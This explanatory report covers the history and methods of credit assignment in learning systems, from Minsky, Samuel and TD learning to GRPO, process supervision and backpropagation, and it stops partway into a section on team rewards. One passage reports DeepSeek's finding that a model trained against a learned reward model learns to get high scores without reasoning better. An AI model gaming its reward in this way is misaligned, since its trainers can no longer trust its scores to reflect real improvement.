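# The credit assignment problem, from Minsky's AI to embedded learners

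## What Minsky's credit assignment problem is

The credit assignment problem is working out which of a learner's many earlier choices, or which of its many parts, were responsible for a result. Chess is the usual example. A player makes perhaps forty moves and then wins, loses or draws, but the result doesn't show which moves mattered. A player can win despite a blunder on move 12, or lose because of one bad move after thirty good ones. To improve, a person or a learning program has to use that single result to judge each move.

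Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem in a paper of January 1961. He had helped organize the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that set up artificial intelligence as a field, and Mitchell's *Symbols versus Cybernetics* describes the 1961 paper as a status report on the field after four years. The problem has since turned up wherever machines learn from results, including the training of neural networks and language models.

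Most later work on the problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by acting and receiving scores. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard terms. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the learner did. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions. An *episode* is a stretch of activity, such as one game, whose rewards are assumed to depend only on actions within it. The *return* is the total reward that follows a given moment, often with a discount on later rewards. The *gradient* is the direction to change a system's adjustable numbers to improve its score. In chess the reward normally arrives only at the end, so without a discount every move in a won game, including a blunder, has the same return.

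### One result and a million decisions

The first learning machines Minsky described in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* were very simple. An animal turns right with probability p, and a trainer who wants it to turn right rewards it for doing so. The reward replaces p with θp + (1 − θ), where θ is a number between 0 and 1. With θ at 0.9, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.55. The animal made only one choice, so credit for the reward doesn't need to be divided.

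A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions before it learns whether it has won, and Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He quoted Allen Newell, who had worked on chess programs and doubted that "win, lose, or draw" gives a program enough information to learn anything in the time available. A rough calculation supports Newell. A game has three possible outcomes, so its result provides at most about 1.6 bits. Sorting a million decisions into good and bad with no prior knowledge of them takes a million bits, which would require more than 600,000 games even if every result provided entirely new information.

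Minsky imagined a game in which winning involves a million decisions, and asked whether the learner could give each decision a millionth of the credit. This works in the long run if the machine's score is the sum of what its parts contribute and the parts vary independently. Any single share is wrong, but a useful part is present at more successes than a useless one, and the effects of the other parts average out. Minsky allowed that some machines of his day came close enough to meeting these conditions, but added that their problem-solving ability was "correspondingly weak".

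Dividing credit equally fails when decisions form a hierarchy, where some decisions determine the value of others. A pawn advance may help an attack but hurt a plan to trade pieces. A learner that averages over both plans will conclude that the advance has no particular value. It could in principle learn the right answer for each combination, but there would be so many combinations that Minsky thought the running times would become "fantastic". He complained that people working on "random neural nets" did not appreciate how urgent this problem was.

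Splitting credit equally has lasted better than Minsky's tone suggests. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) notes that some widely used training methods still give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same credit. Zhang considers this crude but workable when the answer is short.

### Friedberg's program and Samuel's

Minsky's example of failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg that was meant to write other programs for a very simple simulated computer. A typical task was to compute the AND of two stored bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in a set location. A generator produced a random program of 64 instructions, the machine ran it, and each success made the instructions in that program more likely to appear in the same locations again. The method therefore searched for a good instruction at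 each location more or less independently. It solved some very easy problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have.

A learner that keeps trying things similar to its past failures can do worse than random guessing, which at least tries somewhere new each time. For example, changing one instruction in a broken program nearly always yields another broken program. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", in which the landscape of scores is mostly flat, with a few sudden cliffs. Small steps across a flat region don't reveal where the cliffs are, and the gradient there is zero, so it gives the learner no direction to follow.

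In a follow-up, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) changed the generator and the scoring and compared the machine with versions that had no scoring mechanism. They concluded that grading individual instructions can aid learning. Minsky disagreed. Even with these changes and some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine remained slightly worse than chance, and he suspected that the changes had helped only by making the search more random. Both sides may have been right on their own terms, because they used different comparisons. The machine did better with scoring than without it, but still did worse than random guessing. Minsky's comparison seems the better test of whether the machine had learned anything worth having.

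Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. An instruction that fetches a bit is useful only if a later instruction uses that bit. Friedberg and colleagues succeeded at the end of their study by splitting a problem into parts and solving them in order, but Minsky pointed out that this demonstration used no reinforcement.

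Arthur Samuel's checkers program was the successful example. It scored a position by a weighted sum of features, such as mobility and control of the center, and learned by adjusting the weights. It also followed possible moves and replies to a limited depth, scored the resulting positions, and carried those scores back by assuming that each side would choose its best move. The original position then had two scores, one computed directly and one from looking ahead. Samuel called the difference Delta and used its sign as the learning signal. If the look-ahead score was higher, the features that had counted in the position's favor should get more weight.

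So the program could learn at every move, without waiting for the end of the game. This depended on its evaluation being more reliable a few moves later, which is a fairly safe assumption in checkers because exchanges of pieces have finished by then. Temporal-difference learning later turned this comparison of earlier and later estimates into a general method. Researchers now call a learned estimate of the return from a situation a *value function*.

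Delta did not fully solve the credit assignment problem. Samuel found that an early version of his program credited the positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of the earlier positions that laid the groundwork for it. He responded by comparing positions further apart until the difference in their scores was large enough to count, but admitted that this could assign credit too early. Minsky still called the program the outstanding example of its kind and judged it as good as an average human player.

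### Subgoals, graded problems and a device that makes its own rewards

Newell proposed to address the shortage of information by getting more of it from each game. A program should break its problem into goals and subgoals, and when it achieves a goal, it should reinforce the rule that proposed the subgoals that led there. Minsky fully agreed, and an example elsewhere in his paper shows how much intermediate goals can shorten a search. A search of 20 steps with 10 options at each step may involve 10²⁰ trials. Four evenly spaced intermediate goals divide it into five searches of four steps each, for a total of 50,000 trials. However, a person or some part of the program has to know where the intermediate goals are.

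Minsky also wanted designers to order problems carefully. The machine should be able to solve the first in reasonable time with what it has at the start, and the next should need only simple combinations of methods learned on the first. When the machine then succeeds, there are few new decisions to credit. The only alternatives he saw were to build in advanced abilities from the beginning or to search on the scale of biological evolution.

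Minsky also proposed a more ambitious device, which he labelled U. A trainer who can recognize only a finished solution gives the machine no help along the way. U records which signals from the environment have tended to accompany reward, and issues a reward itself when one of them appears again. If U's own rewards can make further signals rewarding, the machine might handle long chains of subproblems and eventually do without the trainer. But U would then learn partly from its own output. Minsky thought stabilizing this loop was a profound problem, and warned that the machine's values might drift to a "nonadaptive" condition.

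Samuel had faced a small version of this danger. An evaluation that counted the squares on the board would always agree with its own look-ahead, because the number of squares never changes, so Delta would be zero. He prevented this by keeping the count of pieces in the evaluation as a term that learning could not change.

Minsky suggested pairing U with a predictor, P, which describes the likely result of an action before the machine takes it. U can then evaluate imagined situations as well as real ones. He found P's training signal "very attractive". P is reinforced whenever the actual outcome resembles its prediction, so nobody has to decide whether the outcome was good.

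More than forty years later, in *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) still argued that credit should extend beyond the final act to the earlier choice that selected the winning strategy. An imagined student in the book objects that this never ends, because something must have led to that choice too, and Minsky concedes that there is no clear limit. He also asks what stops a child who has just learned to move water with a spoon from concluding that frowning helps to fill a cup. Part of his answer is mental experiment, in which the learner varies one element and considers whether the result would change.

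### Credit as a difference between two actions

That suggestion is close to a definition, which the field has otherwise been slow to settle. Pignatelli and colleagues collected later restatements of Minsky's question and found agreement in words but none on the mathematics. Zhang offers a precise version, which in simplified form is:

credit = E[R | chosen action] − E[R | alternative]

R is the result, such as the return, and E is the average over everything left to chance. Both averages start from the same situation just before the choice and use the same policy for all later choices.

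How much credit a move gets depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that from some chess position a player wins 60 percent of games after the move she chose, 55 percent after a quiet move, 10 percent after a blunder and 70 percent after the best move. Her move's credit is +0.05 against the quiet move, +0.50 against the blunder and −0.10 against the best move, and none of these is the one true figure. A common choice of alternative is the average result of the actions the policy would take in that situation, and the difference is then called the *advantage*.

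Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, show the same effect over a whole sequence of actions. Their agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid, which takes at least 13 steps. They replace various subsets of the steps with actions from a baseline policy and average the difference that each step makes. They do this for the same 13 actions with two different baselines. When the baseline acts at random, credit spreads almost evenly, tapering off after the door, because nearly any wrong step spoils the run. When the baseline heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps beyond the door get almost nothing, since the baseline would have taken them anyway. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong.

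An action's credit depends just as much on the policy the learner follows afterward. In another task from Li and colleagues, the first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0; on the other, a coin toss decides. If the learner picks its last action at random, both branches give an average reward of ½, so choosing either one has zero credit relative to the other. If the learner already knows the right last action, the skill branch gives a reward of 1, and choosing it has a credit of +½.

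The learner also has to find out what these averages are. A chess player can set the position up again and try another move, and Li and colleagues point to masters who do this after their games. Many learners have only a record of what happened, and Zhang proves that such a record may not be enough to tell even whether credit is positive or negative. For example, suppose a hidden coin flip determines the learner's action each time, and the reward has always been 1. It could be that action A would have worked every time, while action B would have failed on the occasions when the learner took A. A's credit against B is then +½. If the roles of A and B are swapped, A's credit is −½, but the record is the same. More data of the same kind would not help. The learner must either restore the earlier situation and try the alternative, or assume something about how its past choices came about.

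### Credit over time and credit among parts

*Temporal* credit assignment divides credit among choices made at different times, such as the moves of a game. *Structural* credit assignment divides it among the parts of a system, such as rules, the connections in a neural network or the members of a team. This report counts team members as parts, although Pignatelli and colleagues treat teams as a separate topic. The best-known structural method is backpropagation, which computes a gradient for every connection in a network. In his 2019 argument about how learning to act depends on learning to predict, Abram Demski uses "credit assignment" more broadly than either of these senses.

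Samuel's program assigned credit over time separately from credit among features. It handled time with Delta, which gave each position its own error signal. To assign blame for the error among the 16 features in its evaluation, the program tracked how often the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of Delta.

Friedberg's program had to assign credit both among parts and across steps in time, using a single success signal. Its 64 instructions were parts, each in a fixed location, and the machine had to learn which to keep. They were also steps, because the computer executed them in sequence and a later instruction could undo or correct the effect of an earlier one. Minsky's proposal to credit subroutines addresses both problems, since a subroutine is a group of instructions that runs over a stretch of time.

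## Assigning credit over time, from early reinforcement learning to language models

Suppose a learner makes two choices and then receives a reward of 1 or 0. The first choice is between a good option, which always leads to a reward of 1, and a bad option, which always leads to 0. The second is between left and right, and doesn't affect the reward. A learner that picks at random both times gets an average reward of 0.5. The learner has to work out from its rewards that only the first choice matters.

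REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest *policy-gradient* method, meaning that it adjusts the policy directly in the direction that should raise the average reward. It waits for the episode to end and then changes the policy once for each choice:

change = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a|s)

R is the return, b is a baseline (here the average reward, 0.5), and α is a small step size. The last term is the direction that makes the chosen action, a, more likely in situation s. Both choices get a credit of +0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss.

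These numbers are exactly right for the first choice, because the good option is worth 0.5 more than the average. The second choice should get 0, so its credit is wrong every time. Left follows the good option as often as the bad one, so the errors cancel, but only over many runs. After 100 episodes in which the learner went left, the average credit for left will typically still be off by about 0.05, and reducing that to 0.005 takes 10,000. This is close to Minsky's case of equal shares. REINFORCE is slow, but it needs only the probabilities that its policy gave to its actions, not a model of the world or an estimate of how good any situation is.

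Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets rid of the noise by using a value function, V. After each step it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is the discount (1 here, meaning none). Once the learner has learned V, the starting situation has a value of 0.5, the situation after the good option 1, and the situation after the bad option 0. Choosing the good option gives δ = 0 + 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The second choice then gives δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. After the bad option the two figures are −0.5 and 0. TD learning therefore gives each choice the right credit in a single episode.

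But this works only if the learner can tell the two middle situations apart. If they look the same, both have a value of 0.5, so the credit goes to the second choice (+0.5 or −0.5) instead of the first (0). More experience doesn't help, because the first choice never gets any credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. REINFORCE would still learn the right answer here, because it uses the actual result regardless of what the middle situation looks like.

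### Eligibility traces and Sutton's random walk

Samuel's checkers program had learned from differences between successive evaluations, and Richard Sutton used the same idea in the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, a learner in his 1984 doctoral thesis on temporal credit assignment. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) treated such methods, previously studied only inside larger systems, as a general way to learn predictions. It also gave the first proof that a simple version of them converges to correct predictions.

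Sutton uses a board game to show why learning from a prediction can work better than learning from the actual result. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90 percent of the time. One day she reaches it from a position she has never seen before, and happens to win. A method that learns only from final results would rate the new position as good, while TD learning would rate it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses. Sutton also describes how this can fail. If the player always wins from the bad position after arriving from the new one, TD learning will undervalue the new position, because it gives the bad position the same value however she got there.

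Basic TD learning is slow to carry information about a reward back to earlier situations. If a learner starts with a value of 0.5 everywhere, passes through D, E and F, and then receives a reward of 1, only F's value changes. E's value changes the next time the learner moves from E to F, and D's changes later still. An *eligibility trace* speeds this up. Each situation has a trace that increases by 1 when the learner visits it and then shrinks by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, at every later step (with discounting, it also shrinks by γ). Each δ then changes the value of every recent situation in proportion to its trace. With λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the reward raises F's value by 0.05, E's by 0.025 and D's by 0.0125.

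Setting λ to 0 gives basic TD learning. At λ = 1, the successive differences add up to the gap between each prediction and the final result, so the method makes the same changes as one that waits for that result. The trace is based on the assumption that recent situations matter more. Harutyunyan and colleagues call this a reasonable heuristic that learning could improve on.

Sutton tested seven values of λ on a random walk. Seven positions, A to G, lie in a row. Each walk starts at D, in the middle, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, which counts as 0, or G, which counts as 1. The learner has to estimate the chance of finishing at G from each of the five inner positions. The correct answers for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each.

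In the first experiment, the learner went through the same 10 walks repeatedly until its estimates stopped changing. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. This was surprising because the λ = 1 method best fits the results in the training set. But with only 10 walks, a method that fits the results closely also fits chance variation. With λ = 0, TD learning instead settles on the values that would be correct if moves between positions always happened as often as they did in the sample. In the second experiment, the learner saw each walk only once. The best λ was then about 0.3, because λ = 0 passed information back too slowly. The error was again highest at λ = 1.

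The random walk suits TD learning perfectly because the next move depends only on the current position, which the learner always knows. Sutton argued that most real prediction problems have enough of this structure for TD learning to help, but the experiment can't show how many do.

### Why long delays are hard

Delay hurts both approaches, for different reasons. A method that waits for the actual return includes the effects of every chance event between the choice and the result, so it needs many episodes to average them out. TD learning avoids much of that noise but starts with wrong values, and corrections have to travel back through every step. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct these errors can grow exponentially with the delay.

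Their method, RUDDER, moves the reward back to the step responsible for it. It trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, on finished episodes. At every step the network predicts the return of the whole episode, and RUDDER gives the learner the change in that prediction as an immediate reward. In the two-choice example, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 1 when the learner takes the good option, so RUDDER gives +0.5 at once and nothing for the second choice. A final reward makes the total equal the original reward. In this example the final reward is 0.5 after both wins and losses, so it doesn't favor either option. Because the totals don't change, the best policy doesn't change either, even if the network predicts badly.

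This resembles TD learning, but the network's input includes the whole sequence so far, which lets it use the first choice even when the two middle situations look the same. It also learns from complete episodes, so its task is the ordinary one of finding patterns that go with high or low returns.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a grid with a time bomb. The learner gets a small penalty for each step toward the bomb and a small reward for each step away, but reaching the bomb brings a reward of 1,000 half the time, at the end of the episode. RUDDER learned faster than every other method at every delay, and its lead over TD learning with traces grew exponentially as the delay got longer. The gains were more modest on 52 Atari video games, where the team compared RUDDER with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games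 and PPO on 20, while RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 and PPO on 23. The gains were clearest on four games chosen for their delayed rewards. The researchers warn that training the network takes extra time, that the network handles very long sequences poorly, and that its mistakes can create misleading rewards.

Hindsight credit assignment, a method from Harutyunyan and colleagues, learns how likely each action was given what happened later. If knowing the later situation doesn't change an action's likelihood, the method gives that action no credit for the reward received there.

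### Equal credit for every token

When a language model solves a math problem, each token is a choice, and the reward often depends only on the final answer. PPO handles this with a value function, usually a second model about as large as the first. That is expensive, and it is hard to train accurate values for every token when only the last one gets a reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward replaces the value function:

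advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token of the correct answer gets about +1.73, and every token of the other three gets about −0.58. (Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) So a mistake that the model later fixed in the correct answer gets +1.73, while a sound first step in a failed answer gets −0.58.

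This is the equal sharing that Minsky doubted, applied to the tokens in each answer. Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but doesn't help separate good tokens from bad ones within an answer. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the group provides no signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to rare results, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If only one answer out of 16 is correct, each of its tokens gets about +3.87, while each token of a correct answer in an evenly split group gets +1.

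GRPO works much better than Minsky's argument would suggest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using it to train a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct final answers and for following a set format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, even though its answers could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million graded answers, so errors could cancel over a great deal of data. The model also knew a lot before this training began, which is consistent with Minsky's view that a learner without carefully ordered problems would need advanced abilities from the start. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with smaller models produced no meaningful improvement on the same competition.

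### Scoring answers or steps

GRPO as described so far uses *outcome supervision*, which scores only the final result. *Process supervision* also scores the intermediate steps, so someone or something has to judge them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first broad comparison of the two on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used grade-school math problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome supervision, they trained the model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. For one form of process supervision, they trained it on full solutions written by people.

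They also trained reward models, which score solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will be correct, which makes it a kind of value function. The table shows some of the results. In each case the model generated 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or the reward model selected one.

| Trained on | Selected by | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
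|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Own solutions that the reward model scored highest | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The kind of supervision had little effect on the number of correct answers but a large effect on the reasoning behind them. A model that gets credit only for its final answer can learn steps that are wrong but happen to lead to the right number. The result in the last row is more surprising, because none of the training used labels for individual steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from.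 They suspected that this might be specific to their problems. On easy arithmetic, recognizing a sound step may be the easiest way to predict a correct answer. The figures for faulty steps are noisy because they come from human checks of 200 problems per model, and the raters often disagreed.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the one trained on outcomes. The study tested the models only on selecting solutions, not on providing rewards in training. The human labels were made carefully, but about 20 percent of them were wrong, according to *DeepSeekMath*.

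DeepSeek's results with step scores are mixed. In DeepSeekMath, GRPO did better on two math benchmarks with step scores than with outcome scores. A year later, DeepSeek dropped process reward models from the training of R1 for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human ones are too expensive at scale. Third, a model trained against a learned reward model finds ways to get high scores without reasoning better, and retraining the reward model takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers. It published no numbers for this comparison, and added that its failures didn't mean the approach couldn't work.

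Theory gives some support to DeepSeek's choice. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), prove that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps, as the number of steps grows. An exponential gap would have made outcome supervision impractical for long answers, but even a polynomial gap can be large. If the ratio were the square of the number of steps, learning from outcomes on a 100-step problem would need 10,000 times as much data. The proof also assumes good coverage, which means that the situations and actions a good policy would produce must appear in the training data often enough to learn from. A model that never finds a crucial step doesn't meet this condition on that problem, and grading more of its failed answers won't help.

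### Going back to the first mistake

Unlike most learners, a language model can return to an earlier point in its answer and try again. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in a method called Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO). After a failed answer, the model rereads its reasoning, picks out the first wrong step, goes back to just before it, and writes four new continuations. SRPO compares their rewards as GRPO would, but trains the model only on the new text, so it doesn't penalize the sound steps before the mistake. The model also writes four ordinary answers from the start, which SRPO compares only with one another.

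In theory, choosing the right point to go back to matters a great deal. Suppose a clearly better action is available in only a tenth of the situations the model reaches. Samanta and colleagues show that, in an idealized version of the method, a learner that could always identify those situations would need about a hundredth as many samples as one that went back to random points, and its guaranteed improvement per update would be about 10 times larger.

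They trained two models, with 14 billion and 7 billion adjustable numbers, on 400 olympiad math problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with the larger model and six with the smaller. Resetting to random steps did about as well as GRPO, so the benefit seems to come from finding the mistake. On a separate set of programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster. The model located its own mistakes only moderately well. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, classified about half of its resets as too late, meaning they kept the error in place. At least one of the four new attempts succeeded 28.7 percent of the time after a reset to a point before the error, and 16.3 percent of the time after a late reset.

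The gains on the ten benchmarks call for some caution. The larger model scored 25.5 percent on olympiad problems after SRPO training, against 26.0 percent before any training. If SRPO works by giving better credit to reasoning steps, one would expect some improvement on the kind of problem it trained on. The model's biggest gain was in physics, at 45.5 percent against 26.9 percent with GRPO, but the physics results varied widely between training runs. The programming results are better evidence for the method, though they cover only the smaller model on problems it trained on, scored with held-out tests.

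### What changes with long agent runs

Agents make the problem much larger. A language model working as an agent takes many turns, and in each one it may run a command, edit a file or search the web before it sees the result. Zhang cites one setup for repairing software in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME. If the agent fails because of a bad command on turn 3, GRPO gives that command the same penalty as the dozens of sensible turns after it. A more precise method has to identify which turn mattered and then which tokens within it.

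Intermediate steps are also harder to check. Someone can verify a line of algebra on its own, but whether opening a particular file was a good idea may depend on what the agent does 20 turns later. Of the 42 papers on credit assignment that Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed methods that address this difficulty in some way.

Resets also become less reliable. In a math problem, the text so far contains nearly everything that affects what comes next. An agent may have changed files, sent messages or used a website that has since changed, and restoring the conversation doesn't undo any of this. Comparing two actions fairly requires restoring the outside world as well as the text. Zhang also points out that even feeding the same text back into a model may not recreate its exact internal state, and recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much their results differ.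 If those results differ as much as the results of the two actions do, the comparison is weak evidence about which action was better.

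## Assigning credit among rules, connections and team members

After tracing an agent's failure to the command on turn 3, the learner still has to find out which part of the agent produced that command and needs to change. How well it can do this depends on what information it has about how the parts affect one another. Friedberg's program had no such information and did worse than chance.

### Rules that pay each other

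In the 1970s, John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed classifier systems, which are collections of if-then rules that post messages on a shared list. A rule's condition is a string such as 1#0, where # matches either 0 or 1. When a message matches, the rule can post another message, which may trigger other rules or make the system act. Several rules often match at once, so they compete, and a rule with a higher *strength* is more likely to win. A genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on evolution, replaces weak rules with new ones made by recombining strong ones.

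Strength therefore has to measure usefulness, even for rules that act long before any reward arrives. Holland's method was the *bucket brigade*, named after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. A rule that wins passes part of its strength to the rule that triggered it, and a rule that is active when a reward arrives receives the reward.

Suppose rule A triggers B, B triggers C, and C earns a reward of 100 each round. Each rule starts at strength 100 and passes a tenth of its current strength to the rule before it. A has no rule before it, so the strength it gives up leaves the system.

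| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |

In round 1 only C gains, because B and A each pay 10 and receive 10. In round 2, C pays B 19, so B gains. In round 3, B pays A more than 10, so A gains too. In a chain of 20 rules, the first would gain nothing until round 20. If the rounds continue, all three strengths approach 1,000, where each rule pays and receives 100 a round.

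Each round, B's strength moves a tenth of the way toward C's. This is TD learning with a step size of 0.1, except that the values belong to rules instead of situations. Sutton counted the bucket brigade among the earlier uses of temporal differences. It requires very little information, only which rule triggered each rule.

But a rule can be paid for triggering another rule without improving the system's performance. Suppose a new rule, P, also posts a message that triggers C, but only when B would have triggered C anyway. C divides its payment between B and P, so P gets stronger, although the system would do just as well without it. Researchers call such rules *parasites*. Parasites take payments from useful rules, and may be used by the genetic algorithm as parents for new rules.

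One way to avoid the problem is to stop dividing credit among rules. In Stephen Smith's 1980 thesis at the University of Pittsburgh, the genetic algorithm bred whole rule sets and judged each set by its overall performance. This is now called the Pittsburgh approach, and Holland's is called the Michigan approach. Rules in Smith's system don't pass credit to each other, so a rule can't gain any by triggering another. But a useless rule can survive by belonging to a good set, and testing takes a lot of computation. Trying 100 sets on 50 problems each takes 5,000 runs and produces only 100 scores.

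Eric Baum kept separate credit for each part but changed the economy. In the late 1990s he argued that parts of Holland's system could profit without helping because nobody had property rights. In his own system, Hayek, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, one small program at a time owns the right to act on the world. It buys that right at auction from the previous owner, collects any reward that arrives while it is in control, and sells the right to the next buyer:

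profit = sale price + reward − purchase price

Suppose the right to act is currently worth 60 to the next buyer. A program that does nothing has to pay about 60 and can sell for about 60, so it makes no profit, and a charge for computing time eventually bankrupts it. A program whose move raises the price to 80 makes 20. The market rewards useful programs over idle ones only if prices are roughly accurate. If bids are too low, an idle program can buy at 40 and sell at 60 until a competitor outbids it.

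In 2000, Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported results on Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of colored blocks. Starting from random code, their economy learned to solve almost all random problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could handle at most 8. Even so, most researchers went on to use neural networks, which allow credit to be assigned much more exactly.

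### Backpropagation

Backpropagation computes how a small change to each connection in a network would change its error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, six years before Williams published REINFORCE. A network with two connections in a row is enough to show how it works:

y = w₂w₁x

Let the input x be 1, and let the connections be w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. The value in the middle is then 2 and the output y is 6. The target is 5, and the *loss*, which measures the error, is (y − 5)²/2 = 0.5. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backward:

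1. A small increase in y raises the loss by y − 5 = 1 times as much.
2. A small increase in w₂ raises y by 2 times as much, because the middle value is 2. The gradient for w₂ is therefore 1 × 2 = 2.
3. A small increase in w₁ raises the middle value by x = 1 times as much, and that raises y by w₂ = 3 times as much. The gradient for w₁ is therefore 1 × 3 × 1 = 3.

Both gradients are positive, so both connections should get weaker. Subtracting a hundredth of each gradient from its weight gives w₁ = 1.97 and w₂ = 2.98. The output falls to about 5.87 and the loss to about 0.38. In a large network, the calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it. Computing a billion gradients therefore takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, whereas testing each connection separately would take a billion extra runs.

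The gradient compares each connection with the same connection at a slightly different strength, so it is a guide only to small changes. Comparing each connection with its absence gives a very different answer. Deleting either one would make the output 0 and the loss 12.5, so both are extremely useful by that standard, even though following the gradient would weaken them.

Backpropagation requires a *differentiable* system, one in which small changes have smooth effects that the learner can calculate. Friedberg's program wasn't differentiable, because replacing an instruction changes its behavior abruptly. Backpropagation also requires someone to supply the loss. The learner can then calculate what a change would have done without trying it, because it has a complete formula for itself.

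Backpropagation needs a differentiable formula, which is rarely available for the outside world. A chess program, for example, has no such formula for its opponent's replies. In policy-gradient methods, an algorithm such as REINFORCE or GRPO therefore sets how strongly to encourage each action, and backpropagation computes how to change the connections to do so. If GRPO gives a mistaken token a credit of +1.73, backpropagation will accurately compute how to make the mistake more likely.

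### Could a brain do this?

Step 3 above used w₂ to work out the change to w₁. That is easy on a computer, but in a brain w₂ would be the strength of a synapse, which mainly carries signals one way. To send the error back, the brain would need a second pathway whose strengths continued to match those of the first as the animal learned. This is the *weight transport problem*, one reason Francis Crick and others in the 1980s doubted that brains use backpropagation.

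In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the match doesn't have to be exact. Their method, *feedback alignment*, sends errors back through fixed random connections. If the feedback connection in the example were 1 instead of 3, w₁ would still change in the right direction, though by too little. Random feedback can also change connections in the wrong direction at first, but the forward connections gradually adjust until the feedback becomes useful. The method did about as well as backpropagation at recognizing handwritten digits. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that it did much worse on harder image tasks, so random feedback is probably not a complete solution.

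It was also unclear whether neurons get individual teaching signals. A chemical released across a whole region could signal to thousands of neurons that something had gone well, but not which of them had helped. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues tested for individual signals in mice, in work first released in 2023. They picked two groups of four or five neurons to control a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern toward a target, and activity in the other turned it away. Because the researchers had assigned these roles, they knew what each neuron contributed.

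They recorded from the neurons' cell bodies and from their distant dendrites, the branches where much of the feedback from other areas arrives. The difference between the cell-body and dendritic signals carried information about reward and error, with opposite signs in the two groups of neurons. It also predicted whether a neuron would become more or less active with learning, and disrupting the dendritic signals impaired learning. The two groups were mixed in the same patch of cortex, so a signal broadcast to the whole area can't easily explain the opposite signs. This is the best evidence so far for neuron-specific teaching signals, but it doesn't support backpropagation in particular, because the neurons controlled the screen directly and the mice didn't have to send an error back through several layers.

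### Three porters and a piano

Members of a team usually can't calculate gradients through one another. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed giving each member a *difference reward*:

difference reward = team's result − team's result without that member

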